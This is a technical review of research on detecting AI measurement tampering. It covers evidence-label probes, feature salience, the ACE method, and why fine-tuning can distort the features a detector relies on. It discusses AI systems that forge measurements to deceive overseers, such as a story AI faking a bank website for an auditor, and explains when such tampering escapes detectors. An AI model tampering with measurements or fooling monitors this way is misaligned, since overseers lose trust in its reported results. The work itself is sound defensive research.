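Evidence labels rely on the claim that failed tampering, unlike failed honest work, tends to leave contradictory measurements. A probe also works only if, when an action amounts to an attempt at tampering, the predictor internally represents visible evidence as possible, even if it correctly predicts that the attempt will succeed. Only then can an example with visible evidence resemble one without it. Roger and colleagues call this notion "plausibility" and are not sure that it is fully coherent.

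They also describe another difference between real and fake positives. If the diamond is there, the measurements agree because they share a cause. If someone has forged them, they agree because the forger made each one fit. A predictor may reproduce this difference by computing whether the diamond is there and using the answer for every measurement. Exclusion fine-tuning tries to exploit this structure, while evidence labels try to exploit the traces of failure. The researchers' own judgement of where each property holds can be set beside the results:

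| Dataset | Failed tampering leaves strong evidence | Real positives agree for a shared reason | Probe compared with simple baselines | Whole-model training on evidence labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | yes, less realistically | yes | better | worse than the probe |
| Generated stories | yes | yes | better | not reported for the main version |
| Text properties | no | yes | better | worse than the probe |
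| Function correctness | no | unclear | worse | not reported |

Roger and colleagues suspect that the lack of strong evidence may explain the weaker results on text properties and function correctness. This explanation fits function correctness, where ordinary bugs make the tests disagree, but it fits text properties less well, because the probe beat the baselines there. The probe may have done well there because a fake positive in that dataset requires three separate revisions, each of which imitates one of the properties that the measurements look for. These revisions occur fairly independently, so many inconsistent examples contain one or two of them. Chance disagreements add noise to the evidence labels, but the labels still correlate with the revisions that make up complete tampering.

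Retraining the whole model made detection worse on one dataset with strong evidence and on one without it, so the presence of strong evidence can't explain why the probe did better than the retrained model.

The yes-or-no entries in the table are also matters of judgement. In a follow-up post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers admit that they have found no precise definition for deciding whether a dataset has the right structure. They still expect this structure to make tampering easier to detect than supervisors' mistakes in general, because an honest mistake may not produce a contradiction.

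A commenter on the post objected that there is no sharp boundary between some tampering and wanted behaviour. For example, a system that learns from user ratings can earn high ratings by being helpful or by manipulating users. This is a serious problem for evidence labels, because a failed attempt at manipulation may just produce an unhappy user and a low rating, with nothing contradictory to label. Another participant accepted that such grey areas exist, but thought that rewarding behaviour in these areas would not be catastrophic if enough effort went into analysing the measurements.

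Evidence from failed tampering is not the only possible route to a detector, and Daniels and colleagues got competitive results without any untrusted measurements.

### Changing the mix of examples

A developer doesn't know how many of the untrusted positives are fake, so a method that works only at certain proportions is risky. Roger and colleagues varied the shares of real and fake positives in the diamond data and found that the evidence-label probe and the dirtiness probe stayed accurate across the whole range. This makes sense for the evidence-label probe, because its own training set excludes both kinds of example and their proportions can affect it only through the measurement predictor.

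But when fakes were common relative to real positives, probing after concept erasure did better than both. This method removes from the embeddings the direction that separates untrusted examples with all measurements positive from the rest, then trains a probe on trusted data to predict "all positive". If nearly all untrusted positives are real, that direction also carries much of the information about whether the diamond is there, so erasing it probably destroys some of what the probe needs. With more fakes, the direction carries less of that information. The researchers recommend either a method that does well at every proportion of fakes, which they consider only somewhat true of the evidence-label probe, or a combination of the two methods.

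The choice of tampering tricks also affects scores, which differ between the eight diamond versions. A version that is hard for one method tends to be hard for others. Within a version, though, detectors did about as well on programs built from hard templates that the version leaves out as on programs built from familiar ones. This is an encouraging sign that detectors can catch tricks absent from training, although the same people wrote all the templates for the same small vault.

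When Roger and colleagues replaced CodeGen with Pythia models, which had seen less code in pretraining, all methods scored lower, including the truth-trained probe, and results depended much more on the templates. But the largest of these models, Pythia-410M, still predicted "all positive" with an AUROC of 0.94, close to the 0.96 that the appendix gives for CodeGen. Accurate measurement prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can find the truth in the embeddings.

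Familiarity with Python seems to matter less. In another test, the researchers replaced keywords, symbols and common words in the programs with arbitrary letters. CodeGen's AUROC for "all positive" fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detection scores stayed similar. They conclude that the models mostly rely on patterns in the data that have little to do with what CodeGen had learned about code syntax.

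## Why training on measurements may change what a detector learns

In one experiment, Roger and colleagues altered the generated stories so that the text states outright whether the measurements will disagree. On these altered stories, the evidence-label probe on the frozen measurement predictor failed, and retraining the whole predictor gave similar results. Whole-model training produced a much better detector when it started from the pretrained model. The researchers tentatively suggest that predicting measurements on untrusted examples makes a model "pay attention" to whether anyone will find evidence of tampering, and that this changes how the model generalises from the evidence labels. A detector built on the predictor may then learn whether the overseer would notice something wrong, instead of whether tampering happened, which is what the developer wanted to know. The two answers differ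 on fake positives, where tampering happened but nobody would notice.

Roger and colleagues' idea about "attention" concerns *salience*, which is how strongly and accessibly a model represents a feature, and so how readily later training uses it. They are not making a claim about attention weights, which the benchmark's language models, all transformers, compute to set how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions.

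### How evidence could become salient

Suppose the AI in a story forges the bank's website but forgets that the auditor will also call the bank. The website check will be positive and the call negative. To predict this, the model has to determine which checks the forgery covers, so training rewards it for representing where evidence will appear. Tampering affects the loss only through its effect on the measurements. If the AI makes all three checks falsely positive, the correct predictions are the same as for an honest success, and the loss doesn't reward the model for distinguishing the two cases in its final embedding. It may still distinguish them in earlier layers, where it determines why the checks will pass.

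Evidence is much easier to predict in the altered stories. A predictor that picks up the added statement can predict that the measurements will disagree, and so will not all be positive. Training therefore rewards it for carrying this information to the last position, where it predicts "all positive" and where the detector later reads the embedding.

A detector that starts from the pretrained model could take the same shortcut, because the added statement also reveals the evidence labels, but it mostly did not. The salience hypothesis can explain this only if the pretrained model represents the story's plot more strongly than one added passage. That is plausible, since a plan to deceive an auditor can take up most of a story, but Roger and colleagues did not measure it.

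### What people believe and what is true

The same worry arises whenever a capable model learns from a supervisor who understands less than it does. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that on some tasks such a model did better if training also rewarded it for being confident. This could work if the model represents the truth more saliently than the supervisor's mistakes. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, the Redwood researchers argue that the reverse is very likely in models pretrained on human writing and in models trained to predict measurements that often mislead. A measurement predictor is usually both, so it may represent "what humans think" more saliently than "what is true".

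They still put some hope in the structure of tampering, and know of no particular reason why it should break down in a model for which measurements are very salient. However, the altered stories show that this structure can be present in the data without the detector learning to use it. The alteration only added text and left the plans unchanged, so failed tampering still leaves traces in these stories, but the evidence-label probe fails on them.

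One commenter on the post expected language models to understand people well enough to judge moderately well whether a good score is deserved. A second agreed that asking the model might work even for quite powerful systems, but was less confident about cases that people do not understand at all, such as a model trained to design useful proteins. A third pointed out that penalising an AI system for tampering also gives it an incentive not to distinguish sharply between tampering and wanted behaviour. Tampering could then become less salient even if evidence does not become more salient.

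### A model with two features

A small calculation shows how salience alone could spoil a detector. Let s be 1 if an example has visible evidence of tampering and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if tampering happened and 0 otherwise. The embedding consists of two numbers:

x₁ = a·s + n₁ and x₂ = b·t + n₂.

Here a and b are the strengths at which the model stores the two features. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5.

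In the training data, the two features always agree. Trusted examples have s = t = 0 and inconsistent examples have s = t = 1, so the embeddings form two round clouds centred on (0, 0) and (a, b). The best way to tell the clouds apart is to compare how probable an embedding is in each of them. The logarithm of that ratio is

log [p(x | inconsistent) / p(x | trusted)]
= [x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ − a)² − (x₂ − b)²] / (2σ²)
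= [a·x₁ + b·x₂ − (a² + b²)/2] / σ².

The squares of x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the best detector is linear. Without the constants, its suspicion score is T = a·x₁ + b·x₂.

Real and fake positives both have s = 0, because all their measurements agree. For a real positive, T is just a·n₁ + b·n₂. For a fake positive, t = 1 adds b² to this. The noise in T has standard deviation σ√(a² + b²), so the difference between a random fake and a random real positive has mean b² and standard deviation σ√(2(a² + b²)). The Real vs Fake AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

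AUROC = Φ( b² / (σ√(2(a² + b²))) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a = b = 1, the fraction is 1 / (0.5 × √4) = 1, and the AUROC is about 0.84. With a = 5 and b = 1, it is 1 / (0.5 × √52) ≈ 0.28, and the AUROC is about 0.61.

Stronger evidence does harm because x₁ contains nothing but noise on the examples that count, and the detector multiplies that noise by a. A detector that used only x₂ would avoid this. Its AUROC is Φ(b / (σ√2)), whatever the value of a:

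| a (evidence) | b (tampering) | AUROC on the evidence labels | Real vs Fake AUROC | Real vs Fake AUROC using x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | > 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1 | > 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 2 | > 0.99 | 0.85 | > 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |

In the rows with b = 1, the information about tampering never changes, and a probe trained on true labels would find it. As a grows, the detector gets better at predicting the evidence labels and worse at detecting tampering, so a developer who checks only held-out evidence labels would see an improvement. The last two rows show that a strong evidence feature does little damage if training also strengthens the tampering feature.

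The calculation assumes that noise stays the same as a feature gets stronger, which makes a strong feature more reliable as well as larger. If the noise grows in proportion, so that x₁ = a(s + n₁) and x₂ = b(t + n₂), the best linear detector divides out a and b, and its AUROC is 0.84 at any strength. But training may stop before it reaches that detector. If the weights start at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent still sets them in the proportion (a, b), which gives an AUROC of only 0.52 when a = 5 and b = 1. The first step of AdamW, the method used to train the benchmark's probes, weights x₁ and x₂ about equally, which gives an AUROC of 0.61.

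### Evidence that training favours salient features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments close to this second version of the model. The data contained two features that each matched the label with a chosen reliability, and the researchers could amplify either one along with its noise. Linear models were relatively unbiased. Networks with a single hidden layer of non-linear units preferred the amplified feature, and deeper networks preferred it more strongly. In one test, the networks relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time when another was right 90% of the time, because the less reliable feature was 64 times larger.

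This suggests that retraining a whole predictor to detect tampering could be more prone to the problem than fully training a probe, because a probe can undo a difference in scale between features, while a deep network may keep relying on the larger one.

Retraining can also weaken the feature it doesn't use. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to classify images in which two properties, such as shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. The property that was easier to read from the network before training was always much easier to read than the other afterward. The other property was sometimes harder to read than in an untrained network. A similar effect in a retrained measurement predictor would lower b, whereas training a probe on a frozen predictor cannot. This may be one reason whole-model training did worse than the probe on the diamond data.

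Lovering and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2021. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), they found that one can predict how much a feature will influence a fine-tuned model from how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

The strength of a feature also depends on how hard it is to compute and when the model learns it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variation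 in their internal representations. Its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

In the altered stories, visible evidence is nearly as easy to learn as a feature can be, because the text states it. The model can also learn it earlier, because measurement training comes before training on the evidence labels. But Lampinen and colleagues warn that architecture, optimiser and task interact, and can reverse these biases toward easy and early-learned features.

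### Other explanations

Salience is not the only possible reason why a detector might do badly after measurement training. The training could have erased what the pretrained model knew about tampering, or turned it into a form that no weighted sum can extract. The trouble could also lie in the position from which the detector reads. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Probe trained on true labels | Retraining the predictor on evidence labels | What should help |
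|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is too salient | accurate | no better than the evidence-label probe | weakening the evidence feature |
| Knowledge of tampering is gone | inaccurate at every layer and position | poor, unless training rebuilds the knowledge | starting from the pretrained model |
| Knowledge is no longer linear | inaccurate, although a non-linear classifier succeeds | better than the evidence-label probe | a non-linear classifier on the frozen predictor |
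| The last position is unsuitable | more accurate at other positions | better, if training can bring the knowledge back to that position | reading another position |

Measurement training did not erase the relevant knowledge on the main version of the stories, since the truth-trained probe was nearly perfect there. It may still have erased it on the altered version, where a predictor can rely more on the added statement and less on tracking the plot.

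Fine-tuning tends to change behaviour long before it destroys knowledge. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into several equivalent sequences, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these expansions. In one setting, the fine-tuning text left out half of the rules. The models soon produced almost none of the missing expansions, but they still recognised them and used them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training. The researchers found a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

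The slow loss came from accumulated noise in the weight updates, and the time it took grew with the inverse square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues mostly used a rate of 10⁻⁴. The story predictor trained on the measurements at 10⁻⁶ for fewer than 500 steps, not counting some extra training on next-word prediction. If the same scaling held, a rate 100 times lower would make the slow loss take 10,000 times as many steps. Slow loss is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Luo and colleagues studied a grammar, which is very different from stories about bank fraud.

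Other kinds of training do destroy information quickly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a 2026 paper on describing a model's internal states in words, reports one experiment in which training destroyed information and another in which it mostly moved it. In the first, even newly trained probes lost accuracy, which shows that the information had gone. In the second, existing probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps of the model, but rotating the embeddings back recovered about half of what the probes had lost, and a more general linear correction recovered the rest. An old probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. The frozen-predictor probe avoids this problem because it is trained only after the predictor has stopped changing, but a developer who updates the predictor later would have to retrain the probe.

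If measurement training had made the predictor's information about tampering non-linear, retraining the whole predictor should have recovered some of it. But retraining worked about as well as the probe on the altered stories, so this explanation has little support. It remains possible, because a retrained network could find the hidden feature and still rely on visible evidence. Training a small non-linear classifier on true labels, on top of the frozen predictor, would be a better test.

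Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the truth may be harder to isolate in the last embedding, because that embedding also has to support the prediction of "all positive". But a truth-trained probe succeeded at that position on the main stories, so the position itself does not prevent a probe from working. Evidence could still be most salient there, in which case this explanation is a local version of the salience hypothesis. An easy test would be to probe the embedding at the end of the story, before the questions about the measurements.

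### What fine-tuning does to probes on tool calls

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that seems at first to show that specialised training makes a model's mistakes harder to detect. They trained linear probes to detect when a language model makes an error in calling a tool (an external function such as a search or a calculator). They compared two models built on the same base: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developers tuned to follow instructions in general, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, which had further training on tool use.

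| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.90–0.95 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Correct calls wrongly flagged when the probe catches 90% of errors | 15–35% | 50–60% |
| Correct calls, out of 750 | 53% | 84% |
| Share of errors that are type errors | 79% | 31% |

The lower half of the table gives a reason for caution. Most of Llama's errors were arguments of the wrong type, such as text where the function needs a number. These may be easier to recognise than an argument of the right type with the wrong value. Llama also made almost three times as many errors, which gave its probe more examples to learn from. Yeats and colleagues excluded Llama from their main analysis because of its error rate.

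Across nine models of similar size, including Hermes but not Llama, probes scored about 0.05 higher on models tuned for general instructions than on models tuned for tools. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, since the models differ in many other ways. On a larger collection of about 35,000 calls, probes on five models, including Llama and Hermes, all scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The large gap on the smaller test may therefore be due more to the number and kind of errors than to any effect of tool training on the embeddings.

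Even a clean version of this comparison would not test the salience hypothesis directly. These probes were trained on true labels, so a low score would mean that the information had become harder to read. The salience hypothesis predicts that a detector trained on evidence labels will do poorly even when a probe trained on true labels does well, because the evidence labels lead the detector to a different feature.

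### When measurement training helps

On the diamond data, when Roger and colleagues trained only on trusted examples, detection was slightly better if the model had first learned to predict untrusted measurements. A simple version of the salience hypothesis predicts the opposite. A trusted positive can be read as "the diamond is there" or as "all the checks will pass", and measurement training should make the second reading more salient, even though that reading doesn't separate real from fake positives.

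The predictor must have improved in some way that outweighed this. Perhaps it learned to track what happens to the vault more accurately, which a pretrained code model may do poorly at first. In the two-feature model, measurement training would then raise b as well as a. With a = 5, raising b from 1 to 2 increases the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.85.

This may also explain why the altered stories gave the opposite result. In those stories, a predictor can learn much about the measurements from the added statement without representing the plan any better. Measurement training may help when the model has to represent the situation to predict the measurements, and hurt when it can predict them another way. Roger and colleagues didn't test this, and they describe the gain on the diamond data as slight.

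Two predictors trained on the same task can also differ considerably in what a probe learns from them. Daniels and colleagues rebuilt the predictors and got AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories with the evidence-label probe. They give the 2023 paper's figures as 0.95 and 0.86, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs on the stories fell from 14% to about 4%. If chance differences in training are the cause, as they suspect, then comparing a probe with a retrained model on a single predictor is unreliable, and researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several.

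### Detecting tampering without untrusted measurements

If training on untrusted measurements makes the wrong feature salient, a developer could try to train without them. Daniels and colleagues tested this with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which uses labels only on the trusted examples and treats the untrusted ones as unlabelled text.

Trusted labels alone are ambiguous, because in the trusted data the diamond is there exactly when the checks pass. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates such ambiguity with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can separate them by animal or by background, and ordinary training tends to produce one that uses whichever feature is most salient. The paper's method, DivDis, trains several output heads on one shared network. All the heads are trained to fit the labels and to make predictions on unlabelled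 pictures that are close to statistically independent of each other. One head may then learn the animal and another the background, and a few extra labels show which head to keep.

ACE also trains two heads, but it only makes them disagree on selected examples. For the diamond data, let p_D(x) be one head's probability that the diamond is there and p_M(x) the other head's probability that all checks are positive. Both heads learn from the same trusted labels. On untrusted programs, training repeats two steps:

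1. It computes (1 − p_D(x)) × p_M(x) for each program, which is the probability that the diamond is gone and the checks still pass. With p_D = 0.4 and p_M = 0.7 this is 0.42, whereas with both at 0.9 it is only 0.09.
2. It takes the programs with the highest values and adds the loss −log(1 − p_D(x)) − log p_M(x) for them, which pushes the heads further apart on those programs.

The developer has to choose a minimum share of examples on which the heads should disagree. Daniels and colleagues raised this share gradually from zero to 10% during training. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, so the setting suited the data well. If tampering were much rarer, the method would train the heads to disagree on examples where the checks correctly indicate whether the diamond is present.

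Because tampering only ever makes a missing diamond look present, the heads have distinct roles from the start. When the heads disagree, the one that predicts "no" is the useful detector, so ACE needs no extra labels to choose between them.

On the diamond data, ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence-label probe's 0.985, averaged over eight runs, so a detector can do almost as well there without learning from any untrusted measurements. On the stories, ACE clearly beat the simple baselines and DivDis but remained behind the probe's 0.961, so the measurements did help, either through the predictor or through the evidence labels.

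ACE could be most useful where failed tampering leaves no traces, since there would be no evidence to label. Its main weakness is that its two heads can disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. Untrusted examples are harder than trusted ones throughout, so the heads may disagree on a confusing program whose diamond is safe. Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with methods that make a network represent easy and hard examples more alike. They did not try the two heads on evidence labels, where one head might learn to recognise visible evidence and the other tampering itself.

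## When whole-model training and probing should agree

On the altered stories, retraining the whole measurement predictor on evidence labels worked about as well as training a probe on the frozen predictor. On the diamond and text properties datasets, retraining the whole model gave a worse detector than probing. A two-layer network is enough to show why being able to change every weight sometimes makes so little difference.

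### Why the head moves first

Let x be a list of numbers that describes the input, W a matrix that turns it into an embedding Wx, and v a *head*, the usual name for a final layer that turns an embedding into an output:

f(x) = v · Wx.

W contains the features inherited from earlier training, and the new head v starts at zero. Training a probe changes only v, while whole-model training changes v and W together. Suppose training minimises half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs f(xᵢ) and the labels yᵢ, in steps so small that the weights change continuously. Researchers call this idealisation gradient flow. If

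G = Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢ

is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its remaining error, then the weights change at the rates

dv/dt = WG and dW/dt = vGᵀ.

The rate for W is proportional to v. At the start v is zero, so only the head moves, and W can follow only as the head grows. The two changes also stay in balance, because

d(WWᵀ)/dt = v(WG)ᵀ + (WG)vᵀ = d(vvᵀ)/dt.

The change in WWᵀ since the start of training therefore always equals vvᵀ, so the sum of the squared entries of W grows by |v|², the squared length of the head.

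The norm the head needs depends on the inherited features. If the embeddings of two classes lie far apart, a head with a small norm can separate their outputs, so the errors disappear and training stops before W has changed much. If no head can fit the labels, errors remain and W keeps changing.

The two-feature model shows the size of the effect. In it, a and b are the strengths at which a model stores visible evidence and tampering. Without noise, and with input x = (s, t), W starts as diag(a, b). Inconsistent examples have x = (1, 1) and a target output of 1. Trusted examples have x = (0, 0) and a target of 0, which the model already outputs.

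The embedding of an inconsistent example is (a, b). A probe that starts at zero ends up at the shortest head that gives an output of 1, which is (a, b)/(a² + b²). This head's squared length is 1/(a² + b²). For strengths of 5 and 1, that is about 0.04, which is negligible beside the embedding's squared length of 26. For strengths of 1 and 1, it is 0.5, a quarter of the embedding's squared length of 2.

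The equations for whole-model training also have an exact solution here. The embedding of an inconsistent example keeps its direction and grows by a factor of cosh σ, where sinh 2σ = 2√2/(a² + b²). A fake positive has x = (0, 1), and the last two columns give its output, where higher means more suspicious:

| Strengths (a, b) | Squared length of the probe | Growth of the embedding when all weights change | Fake positive: probe | Fake positive: whole model |
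|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.04 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 17% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.96 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

With strengths of 5 and 1, retraining produces nearly the same detector as probing, with the same weakness that a fake positive looks almost clean. The altered stories would fit this case if the measurement predictor stores visible evidence strongly.

In the second row, the features move considerably, but both detectors agree because the two features start and stay equal. The third row has the same ratio of strengths as the first, but both features are five times weaker. Each update adds equally to the model's responses to s and t, which matters more when the inherited responses are small. Retraining then makes the detector more sensitive to fake positives, so the retrained model is not necessarily worse when the two procedures disagree.

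### Limits of the linear argument

The example uses squared loss, which is lowest when the output equals its target. The benchmark's detectors use cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the score on a correctly classified example becomes more extreme. The balance between W and v still holds, because its derivation does not depend on how the loss weights the errors, but the head keeps growing. With strengths of 5 and 1, a probe needs a squared length of about 3.8 to give a score of 10 before conversion into a probability, which is a hundred times the squared length needed for a score of 1. If the whole model trains for long enough, the features will therefore move noticeably, even though they separated the classes well from the start.

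Larger steps also upset the balance. For a single step with learning rate η, the change in WWᵀ minus the change in vvᵀ is

η²(|G|²vvᵀ − WG(WG)ᵀ),

which is tiny for a small η but adds up over many large steps.

The argument is weaker still because Roger and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so a weight with a very small gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient. After the first step, the short head therefore does little to limit how far W moves. If training on the diamond evidence labels used the same settings as training on measurements, it took 1,250 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. That could move a single weight by roughly 0.025 if every step went the same way, and a common starting size for weights in such models is 0.02. Most steps partly cancel, so the real movement was probably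 much smaller, but these settings don't guarantee that the features changed little.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

The best-known comparison of the two procedures is *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). It concerns image classifiers trained on one kind of picture and tested on another. For example, one classifier was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. Test pictures are *in distribution* if they are of the same kind as the training pictures, and *out of distribution* otherwise.

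The researchers trained on six datasets and tested on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points better than probing in distribution and 7 points worse outside it:

| Procedure | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

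Kumar and colleagues' explanation uses the same two-layer linear model. G is a sum of training inputs, so fine-tuning changes how W responds to those inputs but not how it responds to perpendicular directions. The head adapts to the changed features, so it then gives wrong answers for inputs whose features have not changed. They call this *feature distortion*.

Suppose a model has a single feature, W = (1, 1), and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), with label 2. A probe learns the output weight v = 2 and is correct on every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 must fit the label while keeping W₁² − v² = 1, so it ends with v ≈ 1.25 and W₁ ≈ 1.60, whose product is 2. But W₂ is still 1, so the model outputs about 1.25 instead of 2 for the unseen input (0, 1).

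If the correct output is only 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂, fine-tuning gives 0.196 for the unseen input, close to the correct 0.2. The feature is strong compared with what the task requires, so the head's weights stay small and the feature hardly changes. The same equations can therefore produce either distortion or near-agreement.

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on fine-tuning's error outside the training data. It depends on φ, where

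φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|

measures how badly the starting head v₀ matches the correct head v\*. A new head, whether random or zero, usually matches badly. The longer the path to a good head, the more the features change along the way. If the inherited features are perfect, probing makes no errors out of distribution, while fine-tuning from a random head makes some at every moment of training, apart from special cases in which the data and features line up exactly.

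This suggests fixing the problem by training a probe first, then using it as the starting head for fine-tuning. In the example above, the probe has already removed the error, so fine-tuning would change nothing. This method gave the best average accuracy both in and out of distribution.

Further tests support this explanation. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. Training a probe before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001. Fine-tuning still did worse than probing when it was stopped at the point where it did best on the shifted data, so overfitting late in training does not fully explain the gap.

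Probing did better than fine-tuning only when the pretrained features were good and the distribution shift was large. With features from a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning reached 71% out of distribution on the animal pictures and probing reached 66%. On a test set collected in almost the same way as the training data, fine-tuning reached 92.3% and probing reached 82.7%.

Tampering detectors are trained on partly failed tampering and tested on fully successful tampering, which is a large shift. Feature distortion could therefore explain why training the whole model did worse than probing on the diamond data. However, Kumar and colleagues trained on correct labels for the task they tested, whereas evidence labels fit several rules besides the intended one. A probe trained on evidence labels can therefore rely on the wrong feature, even though it leaves all the inherited features unchanged.

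### What later work confirmed and revised

Later research confirms that the starting head matters, but the effect of its size is more complicated. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the theory to transformers and cross-entropy, treating the network as approximately linear in its weights near the starting point. Under this approximation, the change in an example's embedding is proportional to the learning rate and depends on the starting head and its remaining errors. The change in embeddings grows in proportion to the head's length, while the change in outputs grows with the square of that length. A long head can therefore correct its outputs with only small changes to the features.

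Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model, on 13 text classification datasets. On one of them, the head's length rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during probing but only to 0.96 during ordinary fine-tuning. The features changed less when fine-tuning followed probing, and less still when the researchers artificially lengthened the starting head. So a short head indicates small feature changes only when it starts at zero and the inherited features fit the labels, not when it is random and its errors are large. The theory covers only one pass through the training data and may not describe longer training.

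Long heads also make models overconfident. On another dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after probing and fine-tuning was 21.7%. Dividing all scores by a suitable constant before converting them into probabilities reduced the gap to 5.5%. This division preserves the ranking, so it would not change a tampering detector's AUROC, but it could matter to a developer who sets a threshold on the probabilities.

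Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, revise the remedy of probing before fine-tuning. They study a network that has learned some features perfectly but needs one more. A probe cannot add the missing feature, so it compensates by putting the wrong weights on the existing ones. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the new feature, the head has to readjust, which distorts the old features. In an experiment with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 training examples, probing first delayed the distortion, but the old features ended up about as distorted as under ordinary fine-tuning.

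Training worked when the head learned much faster than the layer below it throughout. The old features stayed almost intact while the network learned the new one, although training took many more epochs. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, in the limit of an infinitely fast head, the number of examples needed grows with the number of inputs but not with the number of old features. Learning all the features from scratch would require a number that grows with both.

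Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite order on the animal pictures, where probing first did better than using a higher learning rate for the head. Perhaps the pretrained image model had every important feature, so a probe could find a nearly correct head. A developer who retrains a measurement predictor could try both methods. Roger and colleagues used separate learning rates for probes and whole models. Combining those rates in one run would resemble the fast-head method, but they report no such test.

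Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the size of the starting weights also affects which features fine-tuning prefers. They analyse networks in which each input has its own path to the output. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, and training selects the one with the lowest total cost. If pretraining started from tiny, balanced weights and gave a feature the weight β, then using that feature with a small new weight z costs approximately

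z² / (2(2|β| + γ²)),

where γ is the size of the new head's starting weights. Features that pretraining used heavily are cheaper. If evidence had β = 5 and tampering β = 1, a zero head would make evidence five times cheaper to use. With γ = 10 the costs would be nearly equal, so a large new head would erase most of the inherited preference. It would also make the network rely more on fixed features, which limits its ability to learn new ones.

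This analysis shows that when features can change freely, networks often learn solutions that use only a few of them. Anguita and colleagues point out that ordinary linear networks with one output have the same bias whether or not their features change, so the simpler models, Kumar and colleagues' theory and the calculation above, don't capture this effect. They also found that the starting scale influenced generalisation in deep image networks and small transformers.

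Newer comparisons also differ on which procedure does better. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained a vision transformer on one style of picture at a time and tested it on others. Of seven methods, probing had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The pictures came from DomainNet, where Kumar and colleagues had found one of their largest gaps in favor of probing, 79.7% against 55.5% for full fine-tuning.

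Kumar and colleagues used a different pretrained model from Li and colleagues, and a small version of the dataset with about 20,000 training images, all sketches. Li and colleagues also report the best out-of-distribution accuracy reached during training, which favours methods whose accuracy later falls. But fine-tuning still did worse on average when Kumar and colleagues selected its best point in a similar way, so this choice cannot fully explain why the results differ.

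Changing only the pretrained model can reverse which procedure does better. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Fine-tuning did worse than probing a frozen model in 28 of 109 conditions. With a model called EEGPT, it did worse in 19 of 24 conditions and scored 5.1 points lower on average, but with another, CBraMod, it did better in 19 of 25 and scored 5.9 points higher. The researchers attribute the losses to feature distortion but did not test a remedy, such as training a probe before fine-tuning. The comparisons on tampering data cover only three datasets, with no reported test of how the result depends on the pretrained model, so they are a weak basis for a general rule.

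### When the last layer is enough

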